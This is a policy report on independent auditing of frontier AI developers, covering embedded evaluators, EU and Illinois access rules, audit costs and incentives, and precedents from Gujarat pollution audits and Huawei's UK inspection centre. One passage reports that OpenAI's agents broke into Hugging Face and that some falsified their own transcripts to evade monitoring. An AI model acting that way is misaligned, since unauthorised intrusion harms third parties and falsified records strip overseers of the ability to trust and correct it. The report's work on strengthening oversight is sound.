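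Both accounts of the dismissals could be true, because an employee who gives an evaluator unapproved information may well break a policy on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened without knowing what the employees shared and what the policy allowed. According to Mowshowitz, all three had been closely involved in the METR investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and all three later described OpenAI's November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni recalled that outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week.

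Whatever the reason for the dismissals, cautious employees might now avoid evaluators altogether. A developer could reduce that fear with a written rule letting staff answer any question from an embedded evaluator, except on listed subjects such as customer data. The evaluator would then be responsible for keeping the answers confidential. Anthropic's encouragement to its staff is a step toward this, but it protects employees less than a written rule would.

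### The evaluators' conditions

On the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers published an open letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's conditions on ownership, business ties and payment. According to Reuters, the letter also calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. It had more than 200 signatures by October. The table compares these conditions with the companies' positions in the October talks and the terms they later announced.

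| Condition in the letter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies don't own or govern the evaluator | Met by METR and Accenture | Met by all four assessors, though OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire |
| No other significant business with AI companies | METR takes no payment; Accenture has a joint business group with Anthropic | Goodfire's work mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |
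| No payment that depends on the findings | Anthropic pays Accenture directly; no reported link to findings | No reported link to findings |
| The evaluator controls its findings | Sought strict control until early October; METR can now publish without approval, with narrow redactions; newcomers need approval | Sought strict control, according to Reuters' sources, but denied wanting to approve full reports; can request redactions |
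| Broad access | METR sees roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see; others see less | A defined task for each assessor, approved staff and no Slack |
| Protection from retaliation | None reported | None reported |

Accenture probably fails the condition on business ties, because a partnership with Anthropic that has a dedicated business group is hard to call insignificant. The last row may matter most in the long run, because an evaluator that publishes a harsh report could lose its access at the next renewal, even with a ban on editing. A fixed term of, say, two years would give the evaluator some protection if the developer could end it early only for a serious breach of confidentiality.

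### Too few evaluators

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Its total contributions in 2024 were $13.6 million, according to CNBC. The commitments are more than five times that amount, but donors may pay them over several years, so METR's annual budget may not have grown as much.

Staff are harder to find than money. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, so the six at Anthropic are at least 12% of them. Sending six people to each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36, leaving few to design tests or do other work. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

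Six people may not be enough even for one developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs predicts that the METR team will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and still leave some unread. He notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. His company has no part in the arrangement and he offers no data, but the team's small size supports his prediction.

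The shortage also makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that the companies give it access and computing credits, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It shares a building with some of their employees, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. It now has a conflict-of-interest policy. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

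Robin Bloomfield, a British specialist in system safety, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have met those they examine. Excluding everyone with a personal connection might leave nobody qualified. METR could instead keep staff with close ties to a developer off the team that assesses it, and publish how many people it excluded.

### What embedding can and can't replace

Placing evaluators inside a company gives them broad access quickly, without new technology. Google's enclave trial needed staff from several organisations and let evaluators send questions to one small model. METR's team, by contrast, can read internal reports, question the people who wrote them and follow up on whatever looks strange. It might discover a second, untested model. No technical system described so far is nearly as useful for answering questions about how a company behaves.

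Placing evaluators inside AI companies protects secrets much less reliably than it protects model weights. A controlled interface can stop evaluators from downloading weights, but someone who leaves for a rival can still remember a training method. Attackers can also break into evaluators' systems. METR disclosed in August that it had two notable security incidents earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. Giving evaluators company laptops reduces this risk because the confidential files stay on the developer's systems, but it could also let the developer see what the evaluators search for and which tests they run.

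Outsiders can't check the result. If METR writes that it read 200 incident reports and found no serious concealment, readers have to trust both METR's judgement and that Anthropic's systems showed it all the relevant reports. An embedded team is better placed than a visitor to notice missing records, but it can still overlook them.

Several of the technical methods would work well alongside an embedded team:

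- A search interface over all agent transcripts and incident reports would help six people cover more ground. It should let them search without showing their queries to the staff they are investigating.
- Tamper-evident logs would show whether anyone had changed a record after the evaluators' arrival.
- A commitment to the model's weights and system prompt would tie METR's report to the version it examined.
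- An enclave would let the team run secret test questions without exposing them to the developer that owns its laptops.
- A controlled interface could return the results of white-box tests while hiding most of the architecture, which Anthropic doesn't let METR see.

Commitments could also make redactions easier to check. Before Anthropic removed anything from a report, METR could take a fingerprint of the full text together with a random number, and publish the fingerprint with the redacted version. The random number would prevent people from guessing a short missing passage, such as a percentage, and checking each guess against the fingerprint. METR would keep the full text and the number on Anthropic's premises, with a sealed copy at a neutral law firm. A court or regulator that later obtained the copy could confirm that nobody had altered the report and judge whether the redactions were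 reasonable.

This would cost almost nothing, but would only preserve what METR had written. A second evaluator would need to see the same evidence to test METR's reasoning. Anthropic could let one reviewer from another organisation spend a week with the unredacted report and its sources, under the same confidentiality terms, and publish a short opinion on whether the conclusions follow. That would take far fewer people than a second embedded team.

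## What laws require developers to open to auditors

METR can read Anthropic's internal reports because Anthropic agreed to it, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. A law could give outsiders a right to see such material. Most laws so far only require developers to publish documents about their safety work or hire someone to assess it. The main exception is the European Union's law, which lets the European Commission demand access to a model itself, including its weights.

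| Rule | Who it covers | Access owed | To whom | Protection of secrets | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Developers of general-purpose models | Whatever the evaluation needs, up to the weights and employee-level access | The Commission and experts it appoints | Confidentiality duties; security checks on experts | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2026 |
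| EU Code of Practice | Developers of the most advanced models, if they sign | "Adequate" access, for example to activations and gradients | Independent evaluators | Evaluators' security and confidentiality rules | None of its own; the Act's fines apply to the duties behind it | Published July 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Materials reasonably necessary for a compliance audit | An auditor the developer hires each year | On-site review, limits on notes and copying, redactions | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Audits from January 2028 |
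| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | None; the developer publishes documents | The public | Redactions | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | None; the developer publishes documents | The public | Redactions | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |

### What the European Commission can demand

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose AI model if the developer's answers to earlier questions don't show whether it is complying with the Act. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most advanced models. An official panel of scientists can prompt this second kind of evaluation by issuing an alert. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests.

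The AI Office normally starts by requesting information, and demanding access to a model would be a later, more serious step. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the power to request information as the foundation of enforcement, because the office can't judge compliance without knowing what a model can do and how the developer trained it. A developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission could use its powers over information and access from 2 August 2026, though developers have another year to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Information requests began in August 2026.

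The Act mentions access only through "APIs [remote software interfaces] or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer could have argued that this meant little more than customers get. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, leaves much less room for that argument. It allows access as deep as any employee's, and lists access to the weights, to the servers that host the model, and to the state of the system while it runs, which evaluators may also change.

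The regulation also addresses some practical problems that evaluators face in voluntary testing. The Commission can set a deadline and specify how fast the model must respond and how many queries it must handle. The developer must ensure that no technical or other constraint seriously impedes the evaluation. That would rule out tight query limits, and the developer probably couldn't refuse access because nobody has built a suitable interface. The access must suit its purpose, so the Commission could hardly demand the model's weights to check whether a developer had published a required document.

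When confidentiality requires it, the Commission can order the developer to turn off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Such an order protects test questions by law, not with hardware as an enclave does. It also works on a model of any size, unlike the enclave evaluations tried so far. But the regulation doesn't specify how the Commission would confirm that the logging is off. The text allows it to request access to the servers to check, or to name an enclave as the required technical means.

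Appointed experts must keep the developer's secrets. Before appointing them, the Commission must consider their security arrangements and any contract they have had with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate the appointment of METR and Apollo, which know the work best but have agreements with the companies. The regulation doesn't exclude them automatically, but a developer could object.

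If the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, the developer has less control over redactions than OpenAI had over those in the report on the Hugging Face breach. The Commission can require the developer to justify every confidentiality claim and briefly describe what each redaction hides. If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. It can also disclose a genuine business secret if an overriding interest justifies disclosure, after giving the developer at least a week to object. These rules apply only to the proceedings, and the regulation doesn't require anyone to publish the results of an evaluation.

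In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before proceedings begin if it sees an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage. A developer competing to release first may fear this more than a fine.

EU law obliges developers to provide deep access only when the Commission asks for it. METR or a university could not invoke this right for its own research. Developers don't have to build anything in advance, although already having a controlled interface would make a short deadline much easier to meet. A developer without one could ask for more time but would have to give reasons.

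How often the Commission asks will depend partly on its staff. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a July 2025 statement by the experts who led drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would face the strictest duties, but warned that the Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

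### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, its chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Those that sign must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk and must give the evaluators adequate access, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Examples of what evaluators may need to access include activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

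That comes close to AL3, the deepest of the three access levels for voluntary testing. Yet in January 2026, six months after the Code appeared, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. One reason may be that the Code gives activations and gradients only as examples of "adequate" access, so a developer can argue that ordinary queries are adequate for the risk in question.

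The Code also exempts a developer from using outside evaluators if it has already shown that the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The first exemption is sensible for a minor update, though the developer makes the comparison itself. Because so few evaluators are available, a developer could often claim the second truthfully. It could also make the shortage worse by offering terms that good evaluators refuse.

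Signatories must also have someone check that their risk management works, and must report the results to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that the Code lets the developer decide who does this, so an in-house team would be enough.

In one of the Code's recitals, the introductory statements that explain its aims, signatories recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure with one another. A recital can help people interpret the Code's commitments, but this one doesn't require anybody to build anything.

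### Disclosure and proposals in the United States

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, which describes how they manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents. Neither law requires an independent audit, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer has to explain how it uses outside assessors but could comply while giving them very little access. Publication still has some value, because developers can face penalties for false statements and outsiders can compare companies' practices.

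Two other California bills deal with who checks AI systems. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would set up a state register of AI auditors. A register might help a developer find a competent auditor, but it wouldn't determine what the auditor can see.

Goyal and colleagues note that some proposed federal legislation would require audits of frontier AI companies. No proposal, including the FRONTIER Act, gives auditors a right of access until Congress passes it. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so auditors can't enforce it either. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four outside assessors, but the accord may have changed little, because Sam Altman had already made his pledge on evaluators.

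### Duties to report incidents

An outside investigation can't begin until someone outside the company knows something went wrong. According to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories to the code must tell the AI Office within two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. Illinois' new law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

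The definition of an incident can matter more than the deadline. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without triggering California's reporting duty, which covers only incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. Illinois' definition might not have covered the breach either. Some of the agents falsified their own transcripts, so the strongest case for requiring a report would have relied on the clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring. But the deception counts only if it demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI could have disputed that it did. The incident seems to fit better under the EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches.

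A developer that has to report an incident doesn't have to let investigators in. In Illinois, the report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. The Code comes closer to addressing the problems METR and Redwood had at OpenAI. One recital says that information about an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company notices the incident, so developers need to keep track of that information beforehand.

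### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, with support from both Anthropic and OpenAI (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*). From 2028, the law requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as part of a shift from requiring companies to document their risk management to requiring them to demonstrate that it works.

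Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and examines whether the developer has met its duties to follow its safety framework, publish certain reports and avoid misleading statements about risk. The Act doesn't require the auditor to decide whether a model is safe.

For this work, the developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. This is the clean-team method, so compliance needs no new technology. The developer can also give an outsider a model for early testing without triggering the reports it must publish at launch, because the Act doesn't count access mainly for evaluation as deployment.

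Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but not on terms that depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would disqualify Accenture from auditing Anthropic.

The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It can redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. These terms are better than those in many private agreements. But the Act entitles the state's Attorney General only to the redacted report, so nobody outside the company and the audit firm is guaranteed to see the redacted material.

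The Act forbids retaliation against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities, their managers or certain colleagues, but it doesn't extend this protection to reports made to the outside auditor. After the dismissals at OpenAI, an employee might well want that protection before speaking frankly to an auditor.

Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so about three would come out between yearly audits. They argue that findings about a model's behaviour go out of date quickly, while findings about a company's governance last longer. An annual cycle therefore suits the audit that Illinois requires better than it would suit tests of the models themselves.

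### A refusal under the Illinois law

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue hires an auditor in 2028. The developer states in its published framework that it checks each new model for hidden objectives, and it has announced that its latest model has none. The auditor asks to run its own computations on the model's activations. The developer refuses and offers instead to let the auditor read its internal test reports on its premises.

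The auditor would first have to show that the word "materials", which the Act doesn't define, includes a working model. The restrictions the Act mentions, such as limits on copying and removal, suggest that legislators were thinking of documents. But the list of restrictions is open-ended, and a model is arguably the most relevant material. A court could accept either reading.

The access must also be reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor's best argument is that the audit also covers the Act's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and that checking whether the announcement was false may require testing the model. The developer could reply that the Act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, and that its test reports show it had good grounds. This reply would probably succeed unless the auditor had found something wrong with the reports.

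If the developer had said nothing about hidden objectives in its framework, the auditor would have almost no argument for examining activations. Developers can therefore reduce what an auditor may demand by promising less.

Security would be a weaker reason to refuse. The Act lets the developer impose security protocols on the auditor, but doesn't expressly allow the developer to withhold something the audit needs. The developer could require the auditor to work on-site through a controlled interface that returns only summaries of the activations.

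If the developer still refuses, the auditor can't sue under the Act, which creates no private right of action. The auditor can describe the refusal in its report, which must explain its methods, the information it reviewed and any material departures from the Act. The developer would struggle to justify redacting the bare fact that it refused. The auditor could also resign, but the developer could then hire a less demanding firm, and the Act doesn't require it to disclose the change.

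Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty. The Act lists failure to have an audit as a violation but doesn't separately mention refusing access, so the Attorney General would have to argue that an audit without the access doesn't meet the Act's requirement. This developer could pay at most $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.05% of its revenue. If it refused the European Commission the same access, it could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover ($60 million).

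### Whether a law should name the method

Neither the Illinois Act nor the EU regulation names enclaves, zero-knowledge proofs or controlled interfaces. There is a good case for leaving them out. A legislature that chose a method in 2024 would have had little evidence beyond a trial with GPT-2. Developers of large models could not realistically have complied with a requirement for zero-knowledge proofs until the systems of 2026 appeared. A law that required a particular company's enclave might have needed amending after the physical attacks of 2025. Goyal and colleagues' experiments also showed that different audits need different access.

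A generally worded requirement can become more demanding without a new law. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which could one day include enclaves. Under the Code of Practice, appropriate safety measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. The Code also recommends recognising developers who find equally safe but more efficient methods.

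Frontier AI auditing has no generally accepted standards yet. Malackowski and Malackowski write that Illinois' law "describes a profession that does not exist". Until standards exist, the developer and the auditor it pays will decide between themselves what access is reasonably necessary. An auditor who asks for a lot may lose the contract to one who asks for less, so auditors could end up with only as much access as the developer wants to give.

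Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, agree that much of the infrastructure for deeper outside evaluation is missing, but they argue that this is a reason to hurry, because early practice becomes the norm and weak practice will be much harder to reform later. They would start with frontier models or the most dangerous uses. Their main precedent is the EU's Digital Services Act, under which auditors of the largest online platforms can get source code and all the data relevant to the audit. The precedent shows that a law can require companies to open trade secrets to private auditors, though losing a platform's source code is less dangerous than losing a frontier model's weights.

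The objection is persuasive, but lawmakers can answer it by specifying what an auditor must be able to do and letting the developer choose the technology. For example, a law could require that auditors be able to put their own questions to the same model that customers use, without the developer reading the questions. A developer could comply by using an enclave or by letting a neutral company host the model. Illinois could also make an unjustified refusal of access a separate violation, and require a developer that refuses access to give written reasons and offer an alternative.

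The EU regulation already works somewhat like this, because the Commission can choose the technical means for each evaluation and the developer has to remove the obstacles. If the Commission required white-box access even once, the developer would have to build a way to provide it, which would make it hard to claim in later evaluations that no such system exists.

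## Costs, incentives and proposals to change them

Where no law requires an audit, a developer weighs the cost of one against what it would bring in. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a structured method for outsiders to examine an AI system. Early tests of the method went well, but the paper finds that companies currently lack incentives to go through such a process.

### What an audit costs a developer

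The auditor's fee is the easiest cost to estimate, and it is small for a large developer. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. That is at most 0.12% of annual revenue for any developer covered by the Illinois law, which applies above $500 million. They acknowledge that some start-ups might give up on a product because they couldn't manage even a limited audit.

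The developer also provides computing power. METR and Redwood used about $400,000 worth of model access in their investigation at OpenAI, though providing it presumably cost OpenAI less.

Engineering costs are harder to estimate, and the paper on Google's enclave trial doesn't report what the trial cost. Much of the work needs to be done only once, including some of the legal work and code review that delayed the enclave trials, so the cost of a single trial is a poor guide to the cost of routine use. If a developer hypothetically spent $5 million on a system and $200,000 on each audit that used it, the first audit would cost $5.2 million, but the average over 20 audits would be $450,000.

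Delaying a launch could cost a developer more than everything else in an audit. If a developer expects a new model to bring in an extra $1 billion a year (another invented figure), a four-week delay costs about $77 million in sales, more than 100 times the fee for a limited audit. Developers can avoid some of the delay by letting evaluators work alongside their own testers, and an audit of a company's records and governance needn't delay a launch.

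The expected cost also includes losses that may never happen. A leak that would cost $1 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening adds $1 million. Nobody can do this calculation with real numbers yet. Hurel and colleagues, for example, rate the risks of each type of access as high, medium or low and don't assign probabilities.

An audit may also reveal embarrassing problems that might drive customers away, and someone suing the company could use the audit report as evidence that it knew about a fault. Brundage and colleagues warn that media backlash against companies that report safety incidents could encourage developers to hide problems and evaluators to soften their criticism.

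### What a developer gains

An audit can find a fault before it causes an expensive accident. The British and American government institutes have found safety problems in unreleased models that the developers then fixed, but those tests used little or no secure auditing infrastructure. The relevant gain from building such infrastructure is therefore the value of finding the additional faults that deeper access would reveal.

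Customers may pay more for a product they trust. Few businesses can test a frontier model themselves, and one credible audit would save many of them the trouble. Courts haven't settled how much care a business must take when using AI, so an audit would also help a customer show that it chose a model responsibly. Manufacturers already pay independent laboratories such as Underwriters Laboratories to certify consumer products, because some buyers avoid uncertified goods.

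Audits could also make AI easier to insure, because they give insurers something to base a price on. Some insurers have started to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies because they can't estimate the risk, while others sell special cover for it. AIUC, a company that works on insurance for AI, has proposed a standard under which businesses could get better terms for using audited models.

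Brundage and colleagues list these gains, along with an advantage in competing for government contracts, but give no figures for them. A manager who has to justify an audit can therefore quantify the fee and the delay but not the benefits.

### A decision rule

Let B be the developer's own gain from building the infrastructure and admitting auditors. C is the cost of doing so, including delay, and D is the expected loss from leaks and unfavourable findings. A developer that considers only its own interests goes ahead when

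B > C + D.

Other people benefit too. Users avoid harm, other developers learn from the findings, and the whole industry is less likely to suffer from one company's disaster, as the nuclear industry did after the Three Mile Island accident. Call these outside benefits E. An audit that is worth having doesn't happen when

B < C + D < B + E.

For example, if B = 2, C = 3, D = 4 and E = 10 (invented numbers, in millions of dollars), the developer would pay $7 million to gain $2 million, so it refuses. Society as a whole would have gained $12 million at a cost of $7 million, so the refusal leaves it $5 million worse off.

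In this example, making the technology free (C = 0) wouldn't change the developer's decision, because it would still expect to lose 4 and gain 2. Reversing the decision takes several changes together, shown here one after another.

| Change (all numbers invented) | B | C | D | Developer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 3 | 4 | −5 |
| The developer can reuse tested software and contracts | 2 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
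| An enclave makes leaks less likely, and the developer gets time to fix faults before publication | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| A large customer insists on an audit | 4 | 1 | 2 | +1 |

A government or charity could instead pay the developer 6 upfront. The developer would gain 1 overall, and the public would get benefits worth 10 for its 6.

The effect of secure infrastructure on D depends on how much of D comes from leaks and how much from unfavourable findings. An enclave or a controlled interface can make leaks less likely, but if it gives auditors deeper access, they may find more faults. For a developer with serious problems to hide, D could therefore rise as the technology improves. The rule also overstates the cost to society in one respect, because it counts the developer's lost sales as a loss even when a safer rival gains them.

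### Why each developer would rather go second

Customers who can't tell safe models from unsafe ones will pay the same for both, which penalises developers that spend money on safety. Economists call this adverse selection. Suppose customers would pay $10 for a model they knew was safe and $4 for one they knew was unsafe. If half the models on sale are safe but customers can't tell which, they will pay about $7 for any of them. A careful developer with costs of $8 loses $1 on each sale, while a careless one with costs of $3 makes $4. The careful developer has to cut its safety work or leave the market.

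An audit costing $1 per sale would solve the careful developer's problem, because the developer could then charge $10 and make a profit of $1. Customers would also wonder why other models had no audit, and the price of those models would fall towards $4. Brundage and colleagues expect this kind of competition to lead more developers to adopt audits over time.

The argument works only for dangers that buyers care about. A hospital will pay more for a model that doesn't leak patients' records, but it has much less reason to pay for assurance that the model won't help a stranger build a weapon. For the most serious risks, most of the benefit of an audit is in E, which customers won't pay for. Brundage and colleagues also point out that some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., don't focus on business customers and may not release products at all.

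Going first is expensive as well. The first developer to run audits in an enclave has to find the bugs, negotiate new kinds of contracts and persuade its security staff. The next can copy this work. If going first costs three times as much as going second, each developer has a reason to wait for the other. The first company to publish an audit may also look worse than rivals whose faults remain unknown, and it loses sales to them while its model is being tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones will be at a disadvantage and the public will still face risks from the rest.

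### Are developers waiting for better tools?

A more innocent explanation is that developers are waiting for the technology to improve. If it is improving quickly, waiting a year can get them a better version for less money. Practical zero-knowledge proofs for large models are only months old, and nobody has yet run a double-blind evaluation on a model that needs many GPUs.

Research on auditing is also at an early stage. For *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents for work on audits that examine how the parts of an AI system function together. Only 58 qualified, and 65.5% of these proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. A developer could reasonably be unsure which of the more than 28 proposed approaches to adopt. But the searches ended in November 2024, so the review leaves out the trials of 2026.

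Developers don't routinely adopt even the measures that need no new tools, such as higher query limits, longer tests and a promise not to train on an evaluator's questions. This suggests that immature tools are not the main obstacle. Apple, Google and Meta also adopted enclaves before the technology had matured, when their own products depended on it.

This evidence is limited because extra testing time can be expensive and a chat service is simpler than a deep audit. It suggests that incentives matter a great deal, but it does not show that the tools are ready for every kind of audit.

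The two explanations also overlap, because tools mature through use. Davis and colleagues found that auditors' access to information and resources significantly influenced how they designed their audits. Auditors without access to frontier developers will keep proposing methods they can't test there, so developers will keep calling those methods untested.

Outsiders can tell whether a developer is waiting for better auditing tools or stalling by what it does in the meantime. A developer that wants better tools can publish a list of the features it needs, pay engineers to build them, and try the tools on an older model. Google did the last of these with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A developer that does none of this but cites immature technology year after year probably has another reason for not deploying the tools.

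### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to please them. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India, to test what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditors.

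Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire auditors, who visited three times a year to measure emissions. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. This was less than the measurements cost, so some auditors evidently weren't taking them.

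The experiment lasted two years and covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. According to 3ie, an organisation that helped fund the research, 233 of them entered the new system, which changed four things:

- Choice: each plant had to use an auditor picked for it at random.
- Payment: auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
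- Checking: a technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Each reading had a 20% chance of a repeat.
- Reward: from the start of the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings were.

The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the same agencies secretly checked a random sample of these plants for comparison.

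Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new system, such reports were 23 percentage points less common, a fall of about 80%. The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them.

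Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. This is strong evidence that the old system had corrupted the reports, and that replacing the auditors would not have been enough.

In 2015 the regulator extended the reform across the state. Its software now assigns auditors at random, and factories pay a fixed price. 3ie attributes the adoption partly to broad agreement, even among factories and auditors, that the old system wasn't working.

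AI companies differ from Gujarat's factories in important ways. Factories that refused an audit could lose their water and electricity. A second person can repeat an emissions measurement, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is deceptive. Random assignment also needs a large pool of auditors, and only a few organisations can examine a frontier model in depth. Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so their experiment doesn't show how well any one would work alone, though they found some non-experimental evidence that rewarding accuracy helped.

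Repeat checks would be the easiest part to copy. A second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the tests, without the first evaluator knowing which. Both evaluators would need exactly the same model, so the developer would have to preserve a copy and publish a cryptographic commitment to its weights. A signed record from an enclave would show what the first evaluator had run. Secure auditing infrastructure could therefore help outsiders check the auditor as well as the developer.

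### Huawei's inspection centre in Britain

British phone networks used equipment from Huawei, and the government worried about relying on a Chinese supplier for critical infrastructure. Under an arrangement with the government, Huawei agreed to let British inspectors read its source code, which is about as sensitive for an equipment maker as model weights are for an AI developer. The company opened an inspection centre in Banbury in November 2010.

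Huawei owns the centre, but the British government has a great deal of control over it. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Inspectors needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, which typically took six months to obtain. British security teams approved the building, and Huawei's headquarters separately approved it to hold all of the company's source code. Every year, an outside accounting firm checked whether the centre operated independently of headquarters.

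By the end of 2018, the centre had 38 staff. They completed 39 product evaluations that year and aimed to examine every relevant product at least every two years. METR has six people at Anthropic.

Reading the code didn't prove that the phone networks were running it. A compiler turns the source code that engineers write into the binary file that a machine runs, and the same source can produce different binaries if the compiler version, the settings or even the date changes. An inspector whose build doesn't match the installed file can't tell whether the difference is harmless or someone has added a secret function. Repeatable builds, the telecommunications equivalent of the reproducible builds used with enclaves, remove this ambiguity.

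Capacity Media reported that the NCSC wanted all Huawei products in Britain to have repeatable builds, so that inspectors could routinely match installed binaries to the code they held. The inspectors also found that Huawei had too little control over security-critical software from other companies, which makes it harder to know what a product contains. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) noted progress on matching binaries during 2020, a decade after HCSEC opened, but no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering.

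In its 2019 report, the board said it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks, and that Huawei had made no material progress on the previous year's problems. According to Li and Soo in the *South China Morning Post*, the board ruled out interference by the Chinese state as the cause of the defects. All the board's members, including those from Huawei, approved the report.

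Huawei probably accepted all this because it wanted to keep selling equipment in Britain. In the decision rule, an important customer raised B above C and D, though both were large. Huawei's experience also complicates the lesson from Gujarat. The inspectors worked at a centre that Huawei owned and still published findings that hurt the company. The government vetted the staff, approved the work programme and chaired the board, so the inspectors had less need to please the owner. An AI developer could pay for its own inspection centre on similar terms if it gave up control over the staff and the conclusions.

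### What the proposals would change

Brundage and colleagues make eight recommendations to speed up auditing. Many of the group work for organisations, including AVERI, METR, Apollo and AIUC, that would gain influence or business from more audits. Their proposals therefore need close examination, though this work is also why they know the practical obstacles so well. The table includes their main ideas and those of two other groups. Some of the payers are inferred, because the proposals don't always name one.

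| Proposal | Effect on the decision | Who would probably pay | What has begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and pilots | Lowers C and the risk of leaks | Charities, governments and developers | Google's enclave trial; METR's placement at Anthropic |
| RUSI's three pillars | Lowers C and the risk of leaks | Developers and evaluators, mainly in staff time | A shared list of risks and controls |
| July 2026 security agenda | Lowers C and the risk of leaks | Governments and developers together | Cloud and AI companies are working on confidential computing |
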